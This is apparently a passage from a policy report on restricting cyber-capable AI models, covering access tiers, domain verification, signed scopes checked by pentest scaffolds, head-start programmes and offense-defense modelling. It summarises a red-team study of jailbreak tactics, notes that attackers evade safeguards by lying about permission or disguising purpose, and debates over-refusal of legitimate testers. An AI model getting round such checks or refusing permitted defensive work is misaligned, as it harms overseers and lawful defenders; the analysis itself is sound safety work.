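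IAPS gives an example with three tiers of access. Major software makers and security vendors could automate whole operations. Smaller security firms and researchers could get proof-of-concept exploits, but not a detailed plan for attacking a particular target. The standard safeguards would still apply to everyone else.

The criminal would be in the bottom tier unless he passed as a small firm. The tester's firm would probably be in the middle tier, so she could prove a flaw but couldn't get a plan for attacking the insurer's network, which she was hired to do. The tiers are only an illustration, but they show that ranking defenders by their importance to society can exclude people whose work is lawful.

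Parts of the proposal are already in use. OpenAI's and Anthropic's access tiers resemble Manage Access. IAPS had also suggested that a small group of important defenders use AI to fix their own software. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) points out that three possible members named in their 2025 report, Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, became partners in Project Glasswing.

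### Binding an agent to its targets

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells an autonomous penetration testing agent. According to AWS's *Enable penetration test*, customers must prove that they own every target domain before they can turn on testing. They can do this by adding a text record to the domain's settings or putting a code from AWS on the web server. *Verify domain ownership* describes a similar rule for Snyk's scanner, whose tests can look like real attacks.

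The tester doesn't control the insurer's domain, but the insurer's IT staff could add the record in a few minutes. The record would be better evidence of permission than anything she could write in a prompt. The criminal couldn't add a record to the other insurer's domain without first breaking in or deceiving someone who works there.

Owning a domain doesn't always give a company the right to attack everything under it. AWS automatically extends approval to subdomains, so an insurer that verifies its main domain can also test its billing site. But if the billing site runs on a payment company's servers, the insurer may have no right to approve the test. A public domain record also contains little information about the computers inside an office network, where penetration testers do much of their work.

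A signed scope can be more precise. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes that the client sign a digital grant listing the permitted targets, actions and dates, and the person running the test. Before every action, the scaffold around the model checks that:

1. the signature is valid;
2. the current time falls within the permitted dates;
3. nobody is reusing an old grant;
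4. the grant is for this copy of the testing software;
5. the grant covers both the target and the action;
6. the software's own settings allow them too.

The agent can narrow the scope during a test but never widen it. If it found the saved password for the car repair company's network, the scaffold would block the connection, whatever the agent had concluded about the password. The same check could have helped in Anthropic's evaluations, where a fictional target shared its web address with a real company, because nobody running the evaluations could have proved control of that address.

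The paper's current version uses a shared secret key, so a signature shows only that the signer has the key. If the tester has it, she can sign her own permission. The paper therefore recommends a pair of keys, so that only the client can sign and the scaffold can only check signatures. Even then, the criminal could create his own pair and call himself the client. Publishing the client's checking key in its domain record would solve much of this problem, because the signature would then come from someone who controls the domain.

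*Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) adds a log that is hard to alter unnoticed. The software computes each entry's digital fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, so changing or deleting one entry breaks the chain after it. Someone could still rewrite the whole log, so the paper suggests storing a fingerprint with an outside party. The insurer and its tester would then have a reliable record if they later disagreed about what the agent did.

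Many agents have much weaker limits. Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS its address ranges in the prompt and told it to stay within them. *ATOBench* (2026), a test of penetration-testing agents, tells the agent to treat the prompt as the declaration of scope and not to ask for clarification. That is reasonable in a benchmark with prepared targets, but in ordinary use a criminal can put any company's address in the prompt.

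Target checks stop a criminal only if he can't remove them, and if he can use the model directly, he can write his own scaffold without them. The checks also can't control where someone uses an exploit after the model has written it. A developer could therefore rely on target checks for agents that run on its own servers, but would need another safeguard for requests to write exploits.

### Selling findings instead of the model

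A seller that keeps the agent on its own servers can also sell a penetration test without selling unrestricted use of the model. AWS says its agent tries to exploit possible flaws, chaining attacks if necessary, and returns confirmed findings within hours. The insurer learns what is wrong with its website and can fix it, while the seller controls the tools and targets.

For the most dangerous models, IAPS proposes a stricter version in which the model's owner, possibly a government, imitates attacks by a hostile state and gives the client only the lessons. In its April 2026 action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI planned to reach small hospitals, school districts and water utilities through security vendors and other intermediaries, because many can't operate such a model themselves.

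The insurer's tester could use a service for routine checks and spend her own time on whatever it missed. But she couldn't ask the model to pursue a hunch unless the seller allowed it, and some clients might decide they no longer needed her. The criminal couldn't order a test of the other insurer's website from a seller that required proof of ownership.

An attacker might still get something useful if the service examined software instead of a network, because a flaw in his own copy of an image library is also a flaw in every other copy. To prevent this, the seller would have to report flaws in shared software to the maintainers and wait for a patch before telling the customer, which would also make honest customers wait.

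The service may need deep access to a client's systems, and a seller's stored reports on thousands of companies would be a valuable target for attackers. IAPS also warns that clients of a government service may fear that intelligence agencies will exploit the flaws it finds, and that a private service may cost too much for those who need it most. These are good reasons to offer several services, but they don't make unrestricted access to the model safer.

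### Head starts before general release

Developers can give some defenders early access to a model, so that they can fix flaws before attackers get the same ability. Project Glasswing was partly an attempt to do this. Ee and Kraprayoon call the time gained an "adaptation buffer". They acknowledge that early access for some delays the model's benefits for everyone else and makes the developer's claims about the model harder to check.

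A US executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a voluntary version in June 2026. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered". Developers of covered models can give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government.

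The Washington Times (2026) reported that an earlier draft of the order had a 90-day period before public release. The 30 days in the order come before release to the partners instead. The order doesn't specify how long the partners then have before the public gets the model. If they had only 30 days, many patches might not be ready, since researchers customarily give maintainers up to 90 days.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in early August that the government had completed the framework on time. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) criticized the secrecy because large companies had seen the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out.

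*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the plan also exempts cheaper open models. This spares small developers some work, but if an exempt model were good at hacking, defenders would get no head start over attackers.

A head start separates defenders from attackers only until the model's general release. Until then, the insurer's tester has to wait along with the criminal unless her firm is a partner. Afterward, both can use the model, subject to its safeguards. She may benefit indirectly if the makers of the insurer's software have fixed flaws in it by then. The criminal may find fewer flaws, but only at companies that have installed the patches.

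### Licensing and accreditation by a public body

A government could license either the models or the people who use them. The June order says its framework doesn't authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. According to the Miami Herald, the administration had reportedly considered mandatory reviews and dropped the idea. A license for a model might require good safeguards, but it wouldn't help the developer tell testers from criminals.

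Accrediting testers would help more. Britain's CHECK scheme already accredits testing companies, and Anthropic accepts CHECK accreditation as evidence for its Red Team tier. A wider scheme could let testers prove their skills and record once, then use the result with several developers. IAPS suggests that an outside body might also be fairer when a developer competes with the applicant. It could also hear appeals from rejected testers.

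A criminal would have to steal, buy or fake a credential, which is harder than lying in a prompt. But a credential has the same weakness as a developer's identity check, so an accredited tester would still need authorization from each client.

An article in War on the Rocks proposes giving federal agencies, critical infrastructure operators and cleared contractors verified and logged access to the strongest cyber tools, with quick approval in a major emergency. Quick approval could have helped Hugging Face, whose staff ran into refusals during an attack. But the proposal leaves out most of the people in this field without a government connection, including the insurer's tester.

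IAPS also suggests legally protecting developers that help vetted researchers with dual-use work under agreed safeguards. This protection might matter as much as the accreditation, because the withdrawal of Fable 5 gave developers a strong reason to refuse doubtful requests.

| Proposal | Effect on the insurer's tester | Effect on the criminal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential access | Help with exploits, but perhaps no attack plan | Standard safeguards | Partly in use at OpenAI and Anthropic |
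| Proof of domain control | Can start once the insurer adds a record | Can't start on the other insurer's domain | In use at AWS and Snyk |
| Signed scope checked before each action | Her agent stays within the insurer's list | Blocked if he can't remove the check or sign for the target | Research proposal with a working example |
| Supervised service | The insurer gets findings, but she has less control | No findings on the other insurer, though perhaps on shared software | In use for ordinary tests; imitation of state attacks is on paper |
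| Head start | Waits unless her firm is a partner | Waits for general release | In use in Glasswing; US framework is voluntary |
| Accreditation of testers | One check could serve several developers | Needs a false or stolen credential | CHECK is in use; a shared license for AI access is on paper |
| Mandatory licensing of models | No direct help | No direct obstacle | Not part of the US framework |

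### Adding "unauthorized" to the thresholds

The simplest way to exempt penetration testing would be to limit OpenAI's thresholds to "unauthorized" operations, but no capability test can determine whether an operation is authorized.

An evaluator tests a model by giving it tools and a target and recording how far it gets. The result depends on the model, the tools and the target, not on whether anyone gave permission. GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy with AISI's consent, and it would have been equally able to take over an identical network without consent. If the threshold depended on permission, the same results would put the model both above and below it.

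An evaluator could instead tell the model that the target's owner hasn't agreed to the attack and see whether it attacks anyway. This is worth testing, but it measures the model's willingness rather than its ability. A model that always refused when the user admitted having no permission would fall below the reworded threshold, yet a criminal could still use its full ability by claiming to have a contract. This is why OpenAI measures ability with versions that almost never refuse.

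Permission is still a sensible condition for using a model, and for deciding what its safeguards should block.

### Measuring the increase over existing tools

A threshold could depend on how much more harm people could do with the model than with the tools they already have. OpenAI's High threshold for biology works roughly this way, with the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

An evaluator could give two similar groups the same practice networks, let only one group use the model, and compare how many people in each group break in and how long they take. The difference would measure how much ability the model adds. To estimate the added harm, the evaluator would also have to estimate how many criminals would use the model and what they would attack.

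The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. If the baseline stays at 2021, a new model's rating includes everything AI has added since then, even help that people can now get for free. If the baseline moves with the best available tools, a model's rating can fall because a rival has released something similar, even though the model is just as dangerous. Two identical models could then get different ratings because one came out first.

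The comparison doesn't separate defenders from attackers either, because a model that doubles the tester's speed may also double the criminal's. It can still show where a refusal would achieve little. For example, if free scanners already find the insurer's outdated software, refusing to help the tester find it protects almost nobody. This makes the comparison useful for choosing safeguards, but a threshold based on it would be unstable.

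### Separate levels for finding, exploiting and operating

Developers could also set separate thresholds for finding flaws, exploiting them and running a complete operation. Tests already measure these abilities individually, with benchmarks for finding and exploiting flaws and AISI's simulated networks for complete operations.

Each level could have its own safeguards. A developer might let most users look for flaws in code, ask for verification before helping with exploits, and allow complete operations only against targets the client has approved in a signed grant. The insurer's tester could then do her whole job. The criminal could still look for flaws, which would help him, but he would have to write the exploits and run the attack some other way.

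One objection is that anyone who has a model has all its abilities, which is why IAPS tells developers to go by the highest score. The objection is decisive for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. For a model on the developer's servers, it depends on how well the safeguards can separate one ability from another. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's safeguards allowed it to explain a flaw but not to demonstrate it, so some separation is possible, though this restriction hinders maintainers. It may be impossible to separate confirming that a login is broken from exploiting it.

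The strongest models may also pass all three levels. If so, separate thresholds would not change the overall rating, but they would still show which safeguards each kind of work needs. Separate thresholds are the most defensible of the three changes because evaluators can measure them and they give developers a reason to treat code review differently from an attack on a live network. OpenAI's cyber thresholds include none of the three changes.

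### When a rival releases a comparable model

OpenAI's framework deals with existing tools mainly through its "marginal risk" provision, which lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. Such a release may make the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's own model may achieve less. OpenAI must first "rigorously" confirm that the rival has released such a model. It must also announce the change, judge that it won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

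OpenAI says the requirement to stay more protective is meant to avoid a race to the bottom. If two companies both followed it, neither could undercut the other. But a company without such a rule could set a very low floor. An open-weight model sets almost no floor, so the condition on overall risk would have to be the main limit.

That condition is hard to apply. Suppose a free model can write the same exploits as OpenAI's model but takes ten times as long. A criminal can already get the exploits, but looser safeguards at OpenAI would let him attack more companies. OpenAI would have to estimate how much more damage would result, and the framework doesn't define how large an increase is "meaningful".

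The provision allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards but doesn't require it to. Even if OpenAI doesn't use the provision, its Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The provision could mean fewer refusals for the insurer's tester, but only after the criminal had found a similar model elsewhere. Ee and Kraprayoon estimate from past trends that open-weight models are about eight months behind the best closed ones. If that holds, OpenAI will repeatedly have to decide whether to loosen its safeguards.

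### OpenAI's middle position and its critics

In the April plan, OpenAI rejected both "unrestricted release" and confining advanced cyber abilities to a small number of selected organizations. It proposed "controlled acceleration", in which trusted defenders would get strong models quickly, with stricter vetting and monitoring as the models become more powerful or more permissive. OpenAI reasoned that attackers would eventually get similar abilities, so defenders should use the time before then.

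The plan also says OpenAI can tighten access after release, for example by lowering a customer's tier or requiring a new login. This makes broad access less risky than publishing a model's parameters, which nobody can take back. But tightening access can't undo what a customer has already done with an exploit.

Some critics think these restrictions hurt defenders too much. In Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, Jaya Baloo of the security company Aisle sets out the best case for restricting the models, then argues that policymakers misunderstand how attackers and defenders work and that limits can widen the gap between well-funded organizations and everyone else. OpenAI's intermediaries might narrow that gap for a small hospital, but they do less for an independent tester who needs to use the model herself.

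IAPS considers unrestricted access to models with state-level hacking ability a serious risk, and wants governments to do more to choose who gets access. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that companies design their access programs without a full view of the threat because they lack the government's classified intelligence. It notes that Glasswing's 12 launch partners were major technology firms, and that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seemed less involved. A government may well know better than a company which water utility a hostile state is targeting, but that wouldn't help it determine whether a particular tester has a contract.

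Ee and Kraprayoon criticize both Anthropic's small group and OpenAI's broader program for lacking a concrete plan to turn model access into better defense. Access does little for a hospital that has no one to test the patches a model writes. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to help choose the defenders who most need support, pay for tools that suit them and send engineers to install the tools. Their example is a US program spending more than $40 million on automated patching for hospitals.

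## Whether restriction shifts the offense-defense balance

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes the offense-defense balance as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. Restricting an AI model can shift this balance toward defenders even if it slows both sides, since a hospital with nobody to test patches gains little from a better model, while a criminal can use one the day he gets it. But a restriction can harm defenders if it mostly slows people who obey the rules.

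### Cost, speed and outcome

Political scientists usually measure the balance by *cost*. If a country needs $3 million of forces to defeat $1 million of defenses, the ratio is 3 to 1. For software flaws, *speed* is often more relevant, since the insurer is safe from an exploit if it installs the patch before a criminal has the exploit ready. The *outcome* is the resulting harm, such as stolen records or a hospital having to turn patients away.

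AI might make an attack on the insurer cheaper to attempt but less likely to succeed. In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considers what would happen if AI made all cyber activity much cheaper. Defenders might gain because they now spend much more than attackers, or attackers might gain because they could afford more attacks. Those extra attacks might steal more data but shut down fewer critical systems.

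Cost is also hard to measure. Lohn (2025) notes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that published estimates of the cost of an offensive operation differ by a factor of a million. OpenAI's thresholds are meant to prevent severe harm, so they should be judged mainly by outcomes, but most of the evidence from 2026 concerns speed or the number of flaws.

Lohn argues that the goal is to push the offense-defense balance further toward defense, whichever side is ahead now. A restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if offense remains easier than defense. The right comparison is between the balance with the restriction and the balance without it.

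*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compares how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers and defenders. It cites the legal scholar Swire, who contrasts publishing open-source code with publishing a map of a minefield. Publishing code helps defenders because its flaws are hard to hide anyway, and programmers who learn of a flaw can fix it. An army that published a map of its mines would learn little from outsiders and lose its protection. Releasing a model that finds flaws is more like publishing code if someone can patch the flaws quickly, and more like publishing the map if they are in old hospital equipment that nobody maintains.

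### More searching on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe study what happens when attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding zero-days. Suppose an image library has ten unknown flaws, and each side searches it at random. A flaw is useful to the attackers only if they find it and the defenders don't. If the attackers find A flaws and the defenders find D, the attackers have, on average, A × (10 − D)/10 zero-days.

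| Flaws each side finds | Zero-days the attackers can expect |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

More searching helps attackers at first, because two random searches rarely find the same flaws. Later it helps defenders, because they have found so many of the flaws that few are left for only the attackers to find.

An equal restriction on both sides can therefore help or hurt defenders. Attackers end up with fewer zero-days if it cuts the number of flaws each side finds from five to two, but with more if it cuts that number from eight to five. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in most software, but the search of Firefox was far from complete after Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version. GPT-6 Cyber later produced evidence for another 81 serious flaws.

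The result also depends on how often attackers and defenders find the same flaws. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers seldom rediscover what defenders find, so defensive searching does little to reduce attackers' supply of flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe reply that the two sides might find the same flaws more often with automated tools than when people search, which would favor defenders. The PHP case slightly supports this, because Wiz independently found the flaw that Calif had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the overlap depends on both sides using similar models, a restriction that leaves attackers with different models could reduce it.

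The calculation assumes that a flaw is harmless once defenders find it and that nobody adds new ones. Lohn expects AI to increase the amount of code that needs protecting. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that the long-run advantage only matters if companies invest in defense, because an attacker who spends a little has the advantage over a company that spends nothing.

### Reasons to expect AI to favor one side

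Lohn collected nine existing arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, then considered how AI might change each one. He found no single answer, but concluded that defenders should gain more if AI does defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with faster discovery of flaws. They could then use their control over their own systems. For example, an insurer can make even a faster attacker wait by locking an account after several wrong passwords or requiring a person's approval before anyone deletes important files.

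*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report by the American think tank CNAS, says AI has helped defenders on balance so far but gives three reasons this might change. The best models are expensive to run, so defenders may be unable to afford them for every system, while an attacker can choose one target. Fully automated attacks could proceed at machine speed. Attackers can also tolerate an unreliable agent better than a company can, because the company needs its systems to keep working.

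The cost argument is strongest for private networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution of Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, a company with 1,000 networks of that size would pay $168,000 to test each one once, while an attacker could pay to attack only one. The cost argument is weaker for shared software, because if the maintainers of an image library pay to search it once, everyone who installs the resulting patches benefits.

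The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects attackers to gain first, though defenders may gain more in the long run. AI can reduce the number of steps needed to find a flaw and write an exploit. Checking alerts and installing patches are harder to speed up, according to the National Academies, because they require coordination across teams and a mistake can disrupt the organization. This plausibly explains why attackers might benefit first, but it doesn't show how long their advantage would last.

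### A race between the patch and the attacker

A simple calculation shows how these factors combine. The numbers in it are invented.

Suppose defenders and attackers are searching independently for the same flaw. Defenders find it at an average rate of d times a year and attackers at a rate of a, with a constant chance of success at every moment. Once defenders find it, writing and installing the patch takes L years. The patch comes first only if two things happen:

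1. Defenders find the flaw before attackers do. The chance of this is d/(d + a).
2. Attackers then fail to find it while defenders prepare and install the patch. The chance of this is e^(−aL), where e is about 2.718.

Multiplying the two gives the chance that the patch arrives first:

d/(d + a) × e^(−aL)

If both rates are one a year and the patch takes half a year, the first chance is 50% and the second is 61%, so the patch comes first 30% of the time. The table also gives the result for a one-week patch.

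| Situation | Patch first if L is half a year | Patch first if L is one week |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 30% | 49% |
| Defenders keep 80% of their rate, attackers 50% | 48% | 61% |
| Defenders keep 60%, attackers 90% | 26% | 39% |
| Both keep 50% | 39% | 50% |
| No restriction, and AI makes both sides ten times as fast | 0.3% | 41% |

The first restriction helps because it slows attackers much more than defenders. The second leaves the insurer less safe than it would be with no restriction. If attackers keep 90% of their rate and the patch takes half a year, defenders have to keep at least 82% of theirs for the restriction to help. If the patch takes a week, they have to keep about 90%.

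Slowing attackers and defenders equally still helps when patching is slow, because attackers find fewer flaws before a patch arrives. For the same reason, speeding up both sides' searches tenfold is disastrous if the patch still takes half a year. Cutting the patch time to a week helps slightly more than the first restriction, without taking away anyone's access to a model.

Each side's rate is the total for everyone searching on that side. Suppose approved defenders make 80% of defensive discoveries and keep their full speed, while a restriction halves the speed of the rest. The defenders' total rate falls by only 10%. The attackers' rate would also fall by 10% if state hackers with their own models made 80% of the hostile discoveries and the restriction halved the speed of everyone else. With both rates down 10%, the chance that the patch comes first would rise only from 30% to 32%.

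This calculation leaves out how attackers learn from patches and public reports. It also treats finding a flaw as the same as attacking with it, although attackers never use most flaws. It can show which quantities matter, but estimating the effect of a real restriction requires evidence about each of them.

### What attackers can use instead

When a model refuses to help an attacker, it slows him only to the extent that his next-best option is worse. Lohn describes three possible situations: a few organizations control the best models, developers sell access but have limited control over customers, or models spread so widely that nobody can restrict them. In 2026 all three existed at once. Developers reserved their strongest cyber models for vetted customers, sold others to the public, and competed with open-weight models, which anyone could download.

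Ee and Kraprayoon estimate that open-weight models are about eight months behind the frontier. If that gap holds, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra around May 2027. In *The Defender's Window*, an August post about OpenAI's defenses, Brockman says some open-weight models have cyber abilities "only a few months behind the frontier", but he gives no measurement. The gap could also vary by task. An open model might be as good as a closed one at scanning for outdated software but much worse at breaking into a hardened browser.

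*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) measured how often AI models help with cyberattacks when asked. The September test gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts, covering eight kinds of attacker ability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another AI model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The leading open-weight model's answers met both criteria for 44% of prompts. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model, and under 1% for the two with the lowest rates.

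The gap is large enough to show that a user refused by a strict closed model can often get an answer elsewhere, but not that the answer works. Each test was a single message, so the results are also little evidence of whether an open model could run an attack lasting many hours. The 44% figure may understate the help available, because someone who downloads a model can retrain it to refuse less. Scale, the company behind the test, sells this kind of testing to AI developers, but that is a minor concern compared with the lack of any measure of skill.

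Many criminals may not need a frontier model. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, says that "even capable mid-tier systems" give criminals a meaningful advantage, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. If the insurer has a forgotten server with a default password, a weaker model may be enough to find it. Restrictions should matter more for zero-days in hardened software, where the best models have a clearer lead and OpenAI's Critical threshold applies.

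The Chinese state-sponsored group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used Claude even though it had to disguise its purpose. This is some evidence that closed models offered attackers something that was harder to get elsewhere, though habit or convenience could also explain the choice, and open-weight models have improved since.

*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that criminal groups and less capable states will get fully autonomous attack agents as costs fall. If so, a restriction's effect on attackers will fade unless developers keep producing better models and restrict those too. The National Academies conclude that access controls may buy time but are unlikely to last.

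### What defenders lose

The defenders' rate is even harder to estimate. Tests have found high rates of false refusal for some requests, but those rates don't measure how much refusals slow defenders. A maintainer who gets no proof of concept from GPT-6 Astra might write one in ten minutes, switch to another model, or give up on the flaw.

There are no good figures on how restricting a model affects defenders. A useful study would give similar security teams the same software, restrict the model for half of them, and compare how long each team took to find and fix the flaws. It would also have to count people who never asked the model because they expected a refusal, and maintainers who didn't hear about a flaw because an independent researcher couldn't prove it.

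Defenders have substitutes too, such as the open-weight models that Hugging Face's staff used during the July break-in. A defender or attacker who is refused access therefore loses at most roughly the difference in capability between the restricted model and the best one available, plus the time it takes to switch. Restriction can still favor defenders if access programs approve enough of them to use the better model and keep most attackers out.

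The defensive work lost to restrictions may also be more valuable than its volume suggests. Blocking an independent researcher makes little difference if a bank's team would have found the same flaw a day later. But if the researcher is the only person examining an obscure library that thousands of companies use, blocking them could leave a serious flaw open for years.

### Patching delay and exploitation in 2026

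The delay before users install a patch, the other quantity in the calculation, is also poorly measured. Lohn writes that users delay because updates can require downtime and restarts, and because a faulty patch can cause the same damage as an attack. An insurer may be able to restart its website at night, but a hospital may have no convenient time to restart equipment that patients depend on. Lohn recommends investing in ways to patch systems while they keep running.

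AI has greatly increased the number of flaws defenders must handle. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck counted 100,222 published flaws by November 13. Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the recent surge to AI-assisted searches.

Part of the increase comes from changes in record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* explains that GitHub and VulnCheck have expanded their catalogues and added old records. The higher count still means more work for the people who install patches, but it doesn't mean that software has become less secure, because even the flaws that are new to the catalogues were often in the software already.

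According to VulnCheck, the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%. That share is an unreliable basis for predicting that twice as many flaws would lead to twice as many exploited ones. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, deliberately avoids dividing the number of exploited flaws by the total number of flaws, because more organizations can now issue identifiers for flaws. It counted 674 flaws newly listed as exploited in the first eight months of 2026, a much slower pace than 1.4% of 100,000 would imply.

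*Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck figures for the first half of the year. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. They exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as before, even though far more flaws were published. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity concluded that frontier models were more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

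The figures support that conclusion for known flaws, but they can't include a zero-day that an attacker has used without anyone noticing. Developers were also restricting their strongest cyber models at the time. This may partly explain the low exploitation rate, so the low rate doesn't show that the restrictions were unnecessary.

Measures of how fast attackers exploit flaws seem to conflict. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Alexander Leslie of the security company Recorded Future, who says the average time attackers took to exploit flaws fell from 72 hours in 2025 to 24 in 2026. VulnCheck's median time between a flaw's publication and its listing as exploited also fell, but from 120 days to 80. Yet the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication dropped from 28.9% to 23.4%. The two companies evidently measure different things, and VulnCheck's median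 can include flaws that attackers ignored for months.

Even so, a small change in speed can matter a lot when attackers do want to exploit a flaw. If exploitation times followed the same constant-chance pattern as in the race, an insurer that took one day to patch would finish before 72% of attacks when the average time to exploitation was 72 hours, but before only 37% when it was 24 hours.

*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes how quickly attackers can exploit published flaws. OpenEMR is free medical records software used by an estimated 100,000 providers. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in OpenEMR on November 8 and set up deliberately vulnerable copies to watch for attacks. The first attacks came the next day, and by November 27 the company had recorded 1,053. One intruder took less than four minutes to steal database credentials and plant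 files for testing whether the server would run outside code.

These were decoys, so the attacks don't show how many clinics lost data. Attackers also used only six of the more than 100 OpenEMR flaws published that month, plus two older ones. But the case shows why assuming a constant attack rate in the race is too optimistic. Attackers learn where to look when a flaw is published, so their rate can jump just as users start installing the patch. None of the eight flaws were on the US government's list of exploited flaws when Baines wrote, so organizations that rely on that list to decide what to patch first could have missed them.

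The two months of private preparation for the PHP flaws gave defenders time to protect websites, but attackers could have found the flaws during that time. A company such as Cloudflare can block known attacks for many websites at once, so some sites could get protection before their owners installed anything. If attackers find such a flaw once a year on average, they have an 85% chance of missing it for two months. At ten times that rate, the chance is 19%. Wiz's independent discovery is only one case, so it isn't enough to establish the real rate.

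### The defender's window

Brockman argues that defenders have a limited time to use frontier AI before attackers have something similar. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, describes this "defenders window" as a chance to strengthen critical systems before powerful offensive abilities become widespread. The argument has several premises:

- Defenders get better models before most attackers do.
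- Attackers will eventually get similar models, whatever any one company does.
- The models can find and fix old flaws faster than people create new ones.
- Organizations will install the fixes before the window closes.

The argument partly supports restriction, because the window would be much shorter if criminals could use each new model immediately. It also supports approving defenders quickly, because the window could close without much benefit if a strict program keeps most of them out.

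The first two premises have reasonable support. OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted defenders early access, and open-weight models have been catching up. The third has some support from Firefox and from OpenAI's and Google's patching tools. Brockman expects AI to write very secure code and prove mathematically that some software behaves as intended. Lohn favors more investment in such proofs but says only a few small pieces of software have them so far.

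The final premise is the weakest. Brockman used ChatGPT to examine his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over an hour. He controlled everything on the site and could accept the risk of breaking it. A hospital making such fixes has to coordinate with suppliers, keep treating patients and find someone who can check the changes.

Slow installation of fixes can use up most of defenders' head start. Suppose defenders have eight months before attackers get a comparable model, and fixes take six months to install. Only flaws found in the first two months will be fixed in time. If defenders find a given flaw at an average rate of once a year, they have a 15% chance of finding it in those two months. If installation took one month, they would have seven months to search and a 44% chance. Searching ten times faster would raise the 15% chance to 81% even with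 the six-month delay, so better models can compensate for slow installation if they speed up defenders' searches enough.

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* accepts that access alone won't be enough. It asks organizations to treat security as an urgent priority and calls on governments and AI companies to fund under-resourced defenders and give them hands-on help. It also suggests other protections for systems that can't be patched without disrupting essential services. The requests are sensible, but the argument depends on how many organizations carry them out before attackers catch up.

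Defenders may not be ahead when the window ends. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that a better model may stop helping once models approach the limit of what is possible at a task. If an open-weight model can already find every serious flaw in an image library, a better model can't find more. Whether defenders end up ahead then depends on how quickly everyone installs the patches.

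### The case that restriction burdens the law-abiding

Opponents of strict limits argue that attackers can switch models, lie about their purpose or steal an account, while honest testers accept the refusal. Oathout and colleagues say that when a frontier model refuses to explain to a developer how a port scanner works, the developer loses help, while an attacker turns to a more permissive model. In the race, this corresponds to the restriction that leaves defenders with 60% of their rate and attackers with 90%.

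The argument is convincing for port scanners and other common tools, because good substitutes exist and blocking the tools protects almost nobody. It is less convincing for new exploits against hardened browsers, because a criminal may find a model that agrees to write one and still not get a working exploit. Scale's test doesn't distinguish these cases because it counts answers rather than successful attacks.

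The argument also tends to overlook criminals who give up or settle for an easier target. These criminals leave little evidence, while defenders whose requests are refused complain in public. Refusal tests show that safeguards burden defenders, but they don't show that attackers avoid a similar burden.

### The case that wide access arms attackers first

Supporters of restriction can accept that it hurts defenders somewhat and still argue that wide access would be worse. An attacker needs one working exploit, while thousands of organizations have to install the patch. Glasswing's thousands of reported but unfixed flaws show that flaws can be found much faster than they are fixed, and the attacks on OpenEMR show how quickly attackers can use what defenders publish. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also notes that tools for finding flaws may help attackers exploit them.

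This argument is strongest against a sudden, unrestricted release of a model that finds zero-days in widely used software. A short delay before such a release could give maintainers time to fix the worst flaws. The argument is weaker as a reason to refuse a vetted maintainer who wants to check a patch, since refusing can delay the fix and leave the software open to attack for longer.

The evidence for this side is also incomplete. A backlog of unfixed flaws shows that defenders are slow, but attackers may never use most of those flaws, and exploitation has not grown as fast as the number of published flaws. The OpenEMR attacks followed a public disclosure, and Baines doesn't establish that the attackers used AI, let alone a frontier model. The attacks therefore support faster patching and more careful disclosure more than they support any particular limit on models.

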